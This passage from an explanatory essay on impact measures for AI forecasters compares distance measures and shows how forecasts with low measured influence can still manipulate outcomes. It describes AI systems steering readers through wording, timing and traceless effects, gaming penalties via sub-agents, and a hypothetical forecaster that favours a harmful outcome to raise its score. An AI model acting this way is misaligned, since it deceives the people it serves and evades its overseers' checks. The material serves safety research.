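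Total variation also depends on where the boundaries between cells are. If one cell holds all withdrawals up to 20% of deposits, a change from 19% to 21% gives a total variation of 1. If the boundary is at 25%, the same change gives 0. Dividing a cell can only raise total variation or leave it unchanged, so finer cells can detect more effects, including trivial ones. Wasserstein distance depends much less on the boundaries, because adjacent cells are close together.

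### Why the comparison must come before the event

Coarse cells don't solve the problem of chaos, where tiny causes have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly as a result, and Alice beats Bob. The world where Alice wins differs greatly from the one where Bob wins under any reasonable coarse-graining. But an election this close could have gone either way for many trivial reasons, so Armstrong and Levinstein do not think the breakfast should count as high impact.

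They propose comparing what was predictable beforehand. If nobody could have known how the apricots would affect the vote, Alice had a 50% chance with either breakfast, and every distance in the table is zero. Similarly, printing a bank forecast will change which depositors meet on the street that day and what they talk about. The newspaper should count this only if it predictably changes the chance of a run or of something else on its list.

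The newspaper should first work out the probabilities in each world and then measure the distance between them. Naiff and Goel give an example of a formula that instead measures the gap between the features of the two worlds and then averages it over the possible outcomes. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of winning in each world and chance settles the two elections independently. The worlds then elect different people half the time, so the average gap is one half, even though the forecast had no predictable effect.

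Lindner and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI agents, averaging over all outside disturbances before making the comparison. Existing penalties compared the agent's path with one baseline path, and in a chaotic environment those two paths diverge whatever the agent does. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did the averaging first.

They also doubt that coarser features are enough. A small disturbance can grow until it changes the weather, which is visible even in coarse features, and a capable AI system might replace the designer's features with its own.

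Better prediction makes chaos harder to handle. A forecaster that could trace every effect of the apricots would know who was going to win with each breakfast. Its probabilities would be close to 0 or 1 in both worlds, so an accidental effect would count as large. With enough foresight, every candidate forecast could be assigned nearly the maximum influence because of changes in the weather, and the rule could no longer rank them. Lindner and colleagues reject limiting the system's foresight as a remedy, because the system needs foresight to avoid side effects.

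Current forecasters are far from being able to trace the effects of a breakfast. Comparing predictions is useful for them because effects they cannot predict cancel out, while any effect they could deliberately aim for still counts.

### Which features should count most?

A newspaper that watches several features has to combine them. Suppose it could publish either of two accurate forecasts of attendance at a festival. The low forecast adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a fatal crush at one narrow gate, because the organisers open fewer gates. The high forecast adds 30 percentage points to the chance that umbrella sales double. If both features count equally, the newspaper publishes the low forecast. It publishes the high one only if it gives the fatal crush more than 15 times as much weight as the doubling of umbrella sales.

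Physical size does not supply the weights, as Naiff and Goel explain using an argument of Armstrong's. An AI system might calculate that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone alive would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that any useful measure of impact needs information about what people care about.

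Lindner and colleagues write the general form of such a measure as

Σ w_x × g(V_x(baseline) − V_x(now)).

Each x is a source of value, such as public safety or the state of a river. V_x measures how good a state is by that standard, w_x is its weight, and g determines how gains and losses count. The ability-based penalties are special cases of this formula. The designer has to supply the values.

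Weights bring back some of the value judgements that the minimal-influence rule was meant to avoid. Weighting deaths requires judging only that they matter, since the distance rises by the same amount whether a forecast causes deaths or prevents them. Developers can also publish the weights before any question arrives, which leaves the forecaster no discretion. But whoever sets the weights can still influence which forecasts the newspaper publishes.

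Naiff and Goel suggest handling disagreement by counting an act as impactful if anyone would, which means using the largest distance that any person assigns. Suppose a depositor and a shareholder assign forecast A influences of 10 and 40, and forecast B influences of 30 and 25. The largest values are 40 for A and 30 for B, so the newspaper publishes B. If it used averages, it would get 25 for A and 27.5 for B, and publish A. Using the largest value protects minorities, but it also lets anyone who assigns great importance to minor effects, such as changes in umbrella sales, control which forecast is published.

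Naiff and Goel also argue that overestimating an action's impact is fairly safe, because it only makes an agent too cautious. This does not hold for a newspaper that must publish a forecast. If it overestimates the influence of publishing 10%, it may publish 60% instead, which could have more influence.

Adding up a separate distance for each feature can miss changes in how the features vary together. Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing, independently of each other. A forecast leads them to rely on the same lender, so that they always fail together, but each still has a 10% chance of failing. Each bank's own distance is therefore zero, even though the chance that both fail has risen from 1% to 10% and total variation over the four combined outcomes is 0.18. For events like these, the newspaper needs to compare the combined outcomes before applying any weights.

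### Displacement and sensitivity

The minimal-influence rule defines influence as displacement, or how far publishing the forecast moves the world from the baseline. Research on performative prediction more often measures sensitivity, or how much the world would change if the forecast changed slightly.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, call a reaction ε-sensitive if the Wasserstein distance between the results of any two predictive models is at most ε times the distance between the models. For the bank, this limits the slope of the reaction function:

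|f(p) − f(p′)| ≤ ε × |p − p′|.

The smallest ε that works is about 1.245, the slope of f at its steepest point, near a forecast of 53%. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces Wasserstein distance with chi-squared divergence, which squares each change in probability and divides the result by one of the two probabilities being compared. This divergence is finite only if the same outcomes are possible in both cases.

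Sensitivity and displacement rank the three bank forecasts differently. The slope of f is lowest at 10% and highest at 60%, so sensitivity ranks 60% last whatever the baseline. With a baseline of 34%, absolute distance ranks 90% last. With a baseline of 60%, announcing 60% has no influence, even though the slope is steepest there.

Low sensitivity does not imply low influence either. Suppose any published forecast convinces depositors that the bank is in trouble, so the chance of a run is 5% if the newspaper publishes nothing and 95% if it publishes a forecast. The slope is zero everywhere because the number makes no difference, but publication raises the chance of a run by 90 percentage points. A limit on sensitivity restricts only how much the chance varies from one published forecast to another, so it does not limit the difference between publishing and staying silent.

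Sensitivity is still useful for judging the effect of mistakes. If the newspaper prints 61% instead of 60% by mistake, the chance of a run rises by about 1.2 points, compared with about 0.4 points if it prints 11% instead of 10%. A newspaper could reasonably use sensitivity to break ties, and with a baseline of 35% it would then publish 10%.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, do use displacement. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its participants' data, compared with their current data:

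max over actions a of the average, over participants u, of E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))].

Here z(u) is participant u's current data, z_a(u) is what that data would be after action a, and E is the expected value. The analyst chooses the participants, the features and the distance. For a video platform, the formula could measure changes in the length and subject of creators' videos, or in the time viewers spend on radical content.

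Performative power depends on the most disruptive action available, while the minimal-influence rule selects the least disruptive accurate forecast. If the bank's newspaper could publish only accurate forecasts and the baseline chance of a run were 34%, its performative power over that chance would be 56 percentage points. The rule would select a forecast that moves the chance by 24 points.

Hardt and colleagues also measure each participant's change before averaging. Suppose a bank has 10,000 depositors with equal balances. A forecast leads 1,000 of them to withdraw and another 1,000 to keep money they would otherwise have taken out. Total withdrawals are unchanged, so a distance measured on the total is zero. The average individual change is 0.2, because a fifth of depositors acted differently. A newspaper publishing the forecast should use the total if it cares about the bank, or the individual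 changes if it cares about its power over readers.

### What a suitable distance needs

All five distances must compare probabilities estimated before the event, over cells that exclude the act of publication. A suitable distance should also have the properties in the table, but no candidate has all of them.

| Property | Total variation | KL divergence, either direction | Wasserstein | Largest single-cell difference | Log-odds |
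|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite for every forecast | Yes | No | Yes, if outcomes have a limited range | Yes | No |
| Does not fade as cells get finer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for a fixed event |
| Limits the effect on anyone with limited stakes | Yes | Yes, more loosely | Only if stakes change gradually | No | Only for the chosen event |
| Separates mild outcomes from severe ones | No | No | Yes | No | Only through the choice of event |
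| Responds strongly to rare events | No | Somewhat | Only if they are far from other outcomes | No | Yes |
| Needs no judgement about how outcomes differ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Two of these properties conflict, so developers have to give up one of them. A measure that uses no information about how outcomes differ must treat them as interchangeable, which means it cannot distinguish mild outcomes from severe ones.

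For a single yes-or-no forecast, total variation seems the best default. It is always finite, is easy to read in percentage points, and limits the harm to any reader with limited stakes. For an amount, such as withdrawals, Wasserstein distance is usually better, because it needs a distance between outcomes and amounts already have one. A newspaper could also limit changes in the log-odds of a few named disasters, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% is a total variation of only 0.9 percentage points.

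If several reasonable distance measures select different forecasts, the newspaper could treat those forecasts as tied and apply its second criterion. If that criterion were the lower slope, a newspaper with a baseline of 34% would publish 10%.

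## How can a forecast measured as low-influence still manipulate?

A distance measure counts only changes in the watched variables, so a forecast can have little measured influence and still change something important if it barely moves those variables. A forecaster that wanted to steer events could exploit this, but the minimal-influence rule can also select a harmful forecast when nobody has that aim.

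### What the watched variables leave out

Suppose another bank lends heavily to the town's shipyard, and the newspaper forecasts the chance that the bank will suffer a run this month. A forecast of either 40% or 34% would be accurate once published.

If the newspaper publishes 40%, the regulator gives the bank an emergency loan and the bank keeps lending. If it publishes 34%, the regulator waits, and the bank cancels the shipyard's loan so it has more cash to reassure depositors. The shipyard is then much more likely to close within a year. For simplicity, assume that the run and the closure are independent in each case.

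| | No forecast | Forecast of 40% | Forecast of 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a run (watched) | 30% | 40% | 34% |
| Chance that the shipyard closes (unwatched) | 20% | 22% | 60% |
| KL divergence for the run | | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| KL divergence for the closure | | 0.001 | 0.382 |
| Total KL divergence | | 0.024 | 0.386 |

The newspaper watches only for a run, so it publishes 34%. That forecast's total divergence is sixteen times that of the 40% forecast.

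The general reason is that KL divergence splits exactly into a watched part and an unwatched part. If V stands for the watched variables and U for the unwatched ones, then

KL(V and U) = KL(V) + Σ q(v) × KL(U given v),

where q(v) is the probability that V takes the value v after publication. The sum is the average divergence in U once V is known. Neither part can be negative, so the measured influence, KL(V), can never exceed the total. But the total can be much larger, because minimising KL(V) puts no limit on the sum.

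Total variation distance leads to the same choice. If it is measured over the run alone, the 34% forecast has an influence of 4 points and the 40% forecast has an influence of 10. If it is measured over both events, the influence of the 34% forecast rises to 40 points, while that of the 40% forecast is still 10.

The newspaper would have done better on average by tossing a coin. The rule failed because the forecast with less effect on depositors had more effect on the shipyard. If the two effects had risen and fallen together, minimising one would have helped to limit the other. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on a similar link when they hope that an AI system could not gain great power without disturbing some of their many variables. The effects can easily move in opposite directions where regulators respond to visible trouble, because a forecast just below their threshold for acting does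 not prompt them to help.

### Influence spread thinly

A measure can also miss large changes in variables that it does cover. Suppose a council will build a hospital on one of fifty sites, half of them north of the river and half south, and each site has a 2% chance. Publishing a particular forecast would raise each northern site's chance to 3% and lower each southern site's to 1%. Each site's chance would change by only one percentage point, but the chance of the hospital being built in the north would rise from 50% to 75%.

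No site's chance changes by more than one percentage point, so the largest single-cell difference is 0.01. But the chance that the hospital goes north rises from 50% to 75%. Total variation is 0.25 because it is the largest change in probability for any group of sites, including groups of one.

Another accurate forecast might raise one site's chance from 2% to 4% and take the two points evenly from the other sites. Its influence is 0.02 under both measures. A newspaper that measured influence by the largest single-cell difference would therefore reject this forecast and publish the one that favours the north.

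Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing summaries of the two distributions, such as their means, variances and peaks. They warn that an AI system might match these summaries while still concentrating probability on outcomes that serve its goals. Suppose each northern hospital site starts at 3% and each southern site at 1%, and publishing the forecast swaps these figures. The highest probability and the spread of probabilities stay the same, but the chance of a northern site falls from 75% to 25%.

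### Rewarding forecasts that leave no trace

Under another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures, influence is low if nobody could later detect it. They imagine someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If we can't tell from all the evidence available today whether that person existed, they probably had very little impact.

In the formal version, an ideal reasoner receives random pieces of data about the world, perhaps fifty years after the AI system's start signal. The measure is how much data the reasoner needs before the evidence favours, by about ten to one, either that the system ran or that it didn't. Needing more data means lower impact.

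A forecaster could lower its measured influence by having less effect or by having effects that are harder to trace. Suppose two forecasts of falling rents would each lead landlords to force out 200 tenants. After the first forecast, the landlords go through the courts, which keep records, while after the second they use threats and leave no records. The second forecast harms tenants at least as much but has lower measured influence, so a forecaster penalised for measured influence has a direct reason to prefer it.

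Armstrong and Levinstein could reply that missing court records would not fool an ideal reasoner, who would also learn where the tenants now live and what they remember. They worry about the opposite problem, that a reasoner with all the data might detect even the most careful system. But nobody can run an ideal reasoner, so the AI system has to estimate what one would conclude, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a system able to modify itself might change how it makes such estimates. If developers relied on human auditors instead, the missing records would matter a great deal.

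### Five low-visibility channels

The wording around a number can affect readers independently of the number. A newspaper might attribute a 34% chance of a bank run to rising interest rates or to the mayor's spending. Depositors might react the same way to both explanations, but voters probably would not.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 2,939 people to write political paragraphs with and without AI help. Readers judged the writers more opinionated and more competent when AI had helped. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. Another 8,798 readers were more persuaded by AI writing when it was more distorted. An editor's approval of an AI system's wording may therefore be a weak safeguard against manipulation.

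A measure of influence can also miss the effect of timing. A forecast released the day before parliament votes on rescuing a bank may change the vote, but the same forecast released after the vote cannot. If the newspaper measures influence only by whether there is a run, it may find the same influence in both cases.

A forecast can also change which people act without changing how many do. Suppose an election forecast leads 5,000 young people to stay home and 5,000 retired people to vote. Total turnout stays the same, but a different candidate may win.

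A forecast can also manipulate through effects that occur after its influence is measured. Comparing the two worlds only at the end of the month would miss the shipyard's later closure, even if the shipyard were on the newspaper's list.

Finally, other AI models may learn from published forecasts. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up some of that model's traits, even though the output seems unrelated to them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a tool for detecting these effects and notes that understanding them better could also help people poison training data. A model is unlikely to learn much from one percentage a week, but it might from a large archive of forecasts with explanations.

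This channel resembles a known gap in side-effect penalties. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can avoid a penalty for increasing its own abilities by creating a second agent, because the penalty doesn't count what the second agent can do. A forecaster that only publishes forecasts can't build another system, but it could influence systems that learn from its forecasts.

### How much steering does a choice of three allow?

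The number of available forecasts limits how precisely a forecaster can steer. Suppose that publishing one of three forecasts at random would lead to some outcome with probability r. The outcome's probabilities under the three forecasts then add up to 3r, so no choice among them can make it more likely than 3r.

If publishing one of the three forecasts at random would cause a disaster one time in a million, a malicious choice among them could cause it at most three times in a million. A choice among three options conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The threefold limit gives little protection against outcomes that are already likely. In the original bank example, choosing at random among 10%, 60% and 90% leads to a run 53% of the time, and choosing 90% leads to one 90% of the time.

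Rounding increases the number of options. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, nine whole-number forecasts are acceptable for that bank, which doubles the capacity to about 3.17 bits. Repetition has a much larger effect. A forecaster that chooses among three forecasts every day can multiply the chance of a rare outcome by up to three each day, and by more than a million over thirteen days.

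Free text gives the forecaster far more options. If an explanation contains forty words that could each be swapped for one acceptable alternative, there are more than a trillion versions, and the choice among them conveys 40 bits. The corresponding limit on influence would allow the forecaster to make a one-in-a-trillion outcome certain. Counting the options therefore no longer rules this out, although real readers are too unpredictable for anyone to achieve it.

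The minimal-influence rule is meant to reduce the forecaster's 1.58 bits to zero by leaving only one answer, but it does so only if the forecaster can't bias the estimates that go into the rule. In the original bank example, reporting a baseline of 36% instead of 34% changes the selected forecast from 10% to 60%. Heitzig points out that an outcome can be used to check only the estimate for the answer the oracle gives. The newspaper therefore never sees what would have happened after the forecasts it rejected, and it sees the no-forecast case only if it sometimes withholds a forecast.

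### Accident or aim?

A rule that happens to select a harmful forecast differs from a predictor that looks for one. Under the formal test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve what it values. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's decision through the outcome to its reward.

The newspaper's rule fails this test for the shipyard. It selects 34% because that forecast is closer to the baseline chance of a run, and it would do so even if the shipyard didn't exist, so the closure is an unintended side effect.

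Suppose the newspaper's owner also scores the forecaster on its predictions of local unemployment. The forecaster expects a score of 0.9 if the shipyard closes, because high unemployment is then easy to predict, and 0.6 if it stays open. Publishing 34% gives an expected score of 0.78, while publishing 40% gives 0.67. The forecast can now affect the score by affecting whether the shipyard closes, so the forecaster has a reason to close it.

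A forecaster with this motive is more dangerous if it can also choose the wording. Suppose a thousand explanations could accompany the 34% forecast, all with the same effect on depositors. Depending on the explanation, the chance of closure ranges evenly from 50% to 70%. An explanation picked at random would give a 60% chance on average, but the forecaster would pick the one that gives 70%, and its measured influence would be the same.

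Bengio and colleagues suggest that aiming at an outcome leaves a statistical pattern, because the system reliably produces something that unaimed behaviour would almost never produce. One closed shipyard is weak evidence of aim, but if one forecaster's reports repeatedly led to shipyard closures in different towns, accident would be a poor explanation.

One proposed defence is to train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what its published predictions cause. Training then gives it no signal that would help it find a harmful pattern. Heitzig adds that the choice of which consistent answer to publish must not feed back into the predictor's training either.

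This is a reasonable defence against a predictor that seeks influence. It doesn't help in the shipyard case, where honest estimates and a fixed rule cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument covers harms that require either many errors that fit together or very large errors, but not harms from honest mistakes.

### Evidence that readers miss the influence

Several recent experiments have tested whether AI-written text can change people's views or choices without their noticing. None used a published probability, so they are more relevant to a forecast's wording than to its number.

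In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

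| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

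Hiding the attempt made it less effective, which suggests that a forecaster would have to give up some influence to avoid detection. But the hidden version still produced sponsored choices at nearly twice the search engine's rate, and only 14.6% of participants reported any bias.

Salvi and colleagues also let each participant swap the book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant differences between the groups. A developer who measured only this share would have missed the chatbot's large effect on which books people chose. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

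Text suggested by an AI assistant can also change people's opinions as they write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found this with 1,506 participants who wrote about social media with help from a biased assistant. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total.

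In one of these experiments, people wrote about standardised testing while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the views of people who wrote without help. Views shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. In the other experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks beforehand and used GPT-4 on topics such as fracking and the death penalty. Most people who saw biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

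Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. But the participants were writing, which may itself change opinions. A comparison group that only read a list of the same arguments shifted less, and a newspaper's readers are more like that group.

Reading AI-written text can by itself shift people's attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, some with an AI summary at the top. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support closer to its position than those who did not. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved readers' support for policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those told that an AI wrote the message believed the label, but it made no significant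 difference to how much their support changed.

Some warnings do seem to work. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT in the winter of 2025–26, and it tried to correct their views. Some participants first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. This warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. Readers may discount a source more if they think it is hostile to their side than if they think it is merely biased. A forecaster that used a low-visibility channel would give them little reason to think it was hostile.

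Most of these studies took place in controlled settings, but between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debating opinions. Users and moderators objected only after the experiment had ended, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). People who don't know they are talking to an AI system can't correct for its influence, whether large or small.

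Measured influence also depends on how researchers record beliefs. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) criticises studies that record only whether people change sides, because these miss smaller shifts. For example, a newspaper that tracked only which side its readers took would miss a reader who went from 55% to 90% confident that a bank will fail, even though that reader may now withdraw their savings.

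### Publishing only a number

A newspaper could prevent manipulation through wording and timing by publishing a single whole-number percentage at a fixed time, with no explanation. The book experiment gives this some support, because most of the chatbot's effect came from persuasive text. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, people chose them only slightly more often than with the search engine, and the difference was not statistically significant.

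This would also deprive readers of the reasons behind a forecast. Bengio and colleagues' system can return the intermediate statements that support a probability, which would help auditors look for hidden goals. Publishing those statements would again allow the wording to influence readers, so the newspaper might show them only to auditors.

But removing the text would not save the shipyard, because the regulator and the bank react only to the number. Any institution that acts at a threshold, such as a lender that automatically refuses loans above a certain risk, can turn a small change in a forecast into a large change elsewhere.

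### Watching more variables

Adding the shipyard to the list would solve the problem, since the newspaper would then publish 40%. But someone would have to think of the shipyard in advance.

An indirect measure may be enough, though. Suppose local unemployment has a 50% chance of rising sharply if the shipyard closes and a 10% chance if it stays open. The 34% forecast raises the chance of a sharp rise from 18% to 34%, while the 40% forecast raises it only to 18.8%. If the newspaper measures unemployment as well as the run, the KL divergence is about 0.077 for the 34% forecast and 0.023 for the 40% forecast, so it publishes 40% even though nobody listed the shipyard.

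The best argument for a long and varied list of watched variables is that important events usually have many consequences, some of which will probably affect a variable on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein add that every new variable makes the penalty harder to evade, because the system has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

That reasoning is more convincing for a system trying to gain great power than for one pursuing a narrow aim. A forecaster trying to influence one court case might disturb almost nothing else. A longer list of variables also gives a dishonest forecaster more estimates to bias. A distant event may also change each watched variable by less than the error in estimating that change, so the newspaper could add many variables without improving its choice.

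### Ignoring banned routes

Another approach is to remove the forecaster's reason for using a channel. Armstrong has suggested a method in which designers name certain routes of influence as banned. The system then evaluates each action as if the banned routes behaved as they would after some default action. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(z | default) × E(score | z, a),

where z is what happens along the banned routes, the sum covers every value z can take, and E is the expected value.

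Suppose the designers ban influence through the shipyard's closure and use publishing nothing as the default. The forecaster that also predicts unemployment must now assume a 20% chance of closure whichever forecast it publishes. Its expected score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 in both cases, so it no longer benefits from closing the shipyard.

The calculation removes the motive to manipulate, but a published forecast can still affect the shipyard. If the newspaper publishes 34% for some other reason, the shipyard still has a 60% chance of closing. A side-effect penalty could count that effect against the forecast, whereas the banned-route method deliberately ignores it. The newspaper could train the forecaster with the banned-route method and still include the shipyard among the watched variables when choosing what to publish.

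The method also requires designers to name the routes, which is the same difficulty as listing the watched variables. They could ban every route by telling the forecaster to ignore the effect of anyone reading its forecast. It would then predict what happens when nobody reads the forecast, as Armstrong's erasure design does, but that prediction is usually wrong once people read it.

### Path-specific objectives

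*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this approach for systems that act over many steps. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. People's political beliefs are one example. The agent's objective counts only effects on reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

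In one test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1. A short route earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short route.

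The other test simulates a system that recommends articles. Users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them, so an ordinary system gains by making their tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated those tastes as delicate and tried three versions of the objective. All three slowed the drift in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

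Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. However, they know of no general way to prove stability.

A bank is not stable in this sense if a forecast of either 10% or 90% would be accurate once published. An honest forecaster with no interest in the outcome could cause a run by publishing 90%. Path-specific objectives would make a forecaster less likely to choose 90% in order to cause a run, but the newspaper would still need a rule for choosing between the two forecasts.

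The method is also difficult to apply. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects over a single step, designers cannot learn from experiments alone how much of an effect passes through a particular path. They also need further assumptions or a simulation they trust. For a newspaper forecast, they would need a model of how readers' beliefs would have developed without the forecast, and an error in that model could leave the forecaster with the incentive they meant to remove.

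## Can a forecast's influence be measured?

To apply the minimal-influence rule, the newspaper needs to know the chance of a run, f(p), after each forecast p it might publish, and the chance, b, if it publishes nothing. But it publishes only one forecast, and the bank then either suffers a run or doesn't. Nobody sees what would have happened if the newspaper had published a different forecast or none.

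To get the missing numbers, the newspaper can withhold or vary forecasts at random across many similar cases and compare the outcomes, or it can ask the forecaster for estimates. Experiments are more trustworthy, but they often need more cases than a forecaster has.

### What past records leave out

A newspaper with a long record can check whether its forecasts were accurate. If it published 10% for 500 similar banks and about 50 of them suffered runs, f(0.1) is close to 0.1. But the record would look the same whether the baseline was 5% or 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that, for predictive models in general, data collected while a model is in use can confirm that it fits the world it helped to produce, but usually can't show how another model would have done.

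Comparing banks that received different forecasts is not enough to measure the forecasts' influence. Suppose the newspaper always publishes a 60% chance of a run for banks with thin reserves and 10% for the rest. More of the first group will suffer runs, but the cause could be the forecast or the thin reserves. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that when a fixed rule turns a case's features into a forecast, records alone cannot in general identify the forecast's effect.

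They also show that an analyst who ignores that effect can mispredict outcomes when the forecasts change. Suppose each extra point of forecast raises the outcome by half a point, and the analyst trains a model on old outcomes without recording the old forecasts. If the newspaper's new forecasts are 20 points higher, the model's predictions will be 10 points too low.

Randomness in the forecasts can help measure their influence, and so can rounding. If the newspaper rounds to the nearest ten, a bank with an estimated risk of 44% gets a published 40%, and a nearly identical bank at 46% gets 50%. Across many such pairs, any large difference in outcomes between the banks rounded down and those rounded up probably comes from the forecast, as long as the underlying risk changes smoothly with the estimate. Both methods require a record of what the newspaper published.

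Recording how people respond to a forecast also helps to measure its influence. Wisconsin gave schools dropout forecasts for pupils in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically collected data on how schools acted on them. Without such data, an analyst who found that the forecasts had changed graduation rates would struggle to explain how.

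In medicine, the missing outcomes can hide serious harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look accurate. In the reverse case, a warning that a patient will return to hospital prompts follow-up care that prevents the return, so the warning counts as an error even though it helped the patient.

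### Varying forecasts at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a direct test of whether yes-or-no predictions influence outcomes. A coin toss decides which prediction each case receives, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average.

Random forecasts are usually false, and publishing 90% for a sound bank could start a run. Armstrong's erasure design avoids false statements by withholding forecasts at random, but it measures only the baseline. The newspaper could instead choose at random among 10%, 60% and 90%, each of which would be accurate if published, but it would then cause some runs on purpose. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that where effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be wrong to use a predictive model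 at all unless another method can detect its influence.

The test, which compares group averages, can also miss influence that differs between cases. If a forecast raises the chance of a run by ten percentage points at half the banks and lowers it by ten at the other half, the averages still match. So a negative result doesn't rule out influence, though a positive one is good evidence of it.

Experiments on individual readers have a different weakness, because readers react to one another. Suppose the newspaper shows a forecast to a random 1% of a bank's depositors, and 5% of them withdraw because of it. If every ten withdrawals prompt six more, publishing the forecast to everyone would lead 12.5% to withdraw, but the experiment would measure only the first 5%.

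One remedy is to assign whole groups at random, so that most of the interaction between people happens within a group. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a German employment service that tries out a model of unemployment risk in randomly selected job centres. But job seekers at one centre share a local economy, so each additional person provides less new information. With 200 people per centre and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the experiment would need about five times as many people as one that assigned individuals at random.

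### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the chance of an event is p₁ without a forecast and p₂ with one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent cases. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases.

| Chance without a forecast | Chance with a forecast | Cases needed in each group |
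|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 8,400 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,400 |
| 30% | 10% | 60 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

A common shortcut uses the 30% baseline to calculate the random variation in both groups, and gives about 8,200 cases for the two-point shift and 1,300 for the five-point shift. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula that gives only about 4,100 for the two-point shift. With that many cases, the expected result only just reaches the threshold for significance, so the experiment would miss the effect about half the time.

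Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried their test on records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section, but the effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. They found no effect in the women's section.

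Large effects on the bank would be much easier to detect. Sixty similar banks in each group would usually be enough to show that a forecast of 10% lowers the chance of a run from 30% to 10%. But applying the minimal-influence rule often requires a precise estimate of the baseline. In the original bank example, the selected forecast changes from 10% to 60% when the baseline passes 35%. To estimate a baseline of 34% to within one point, with 95% confidence, the newspaper would need about 8,600 withheld forecasts. If it withheld one in a hundred, it would have to make 860,000 forecasts.

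A particular election happens only once, so no such test is possible for it. Even if every US presidential election counted as a similar case, detecting a shift from 30% to 35% would take about 2,750 elections, or 11,000 years. Researchers can instead measure how individual voters react and use a model to estimate the effect on the result, but the estimate then depends on the model.

### Measured influence in online search

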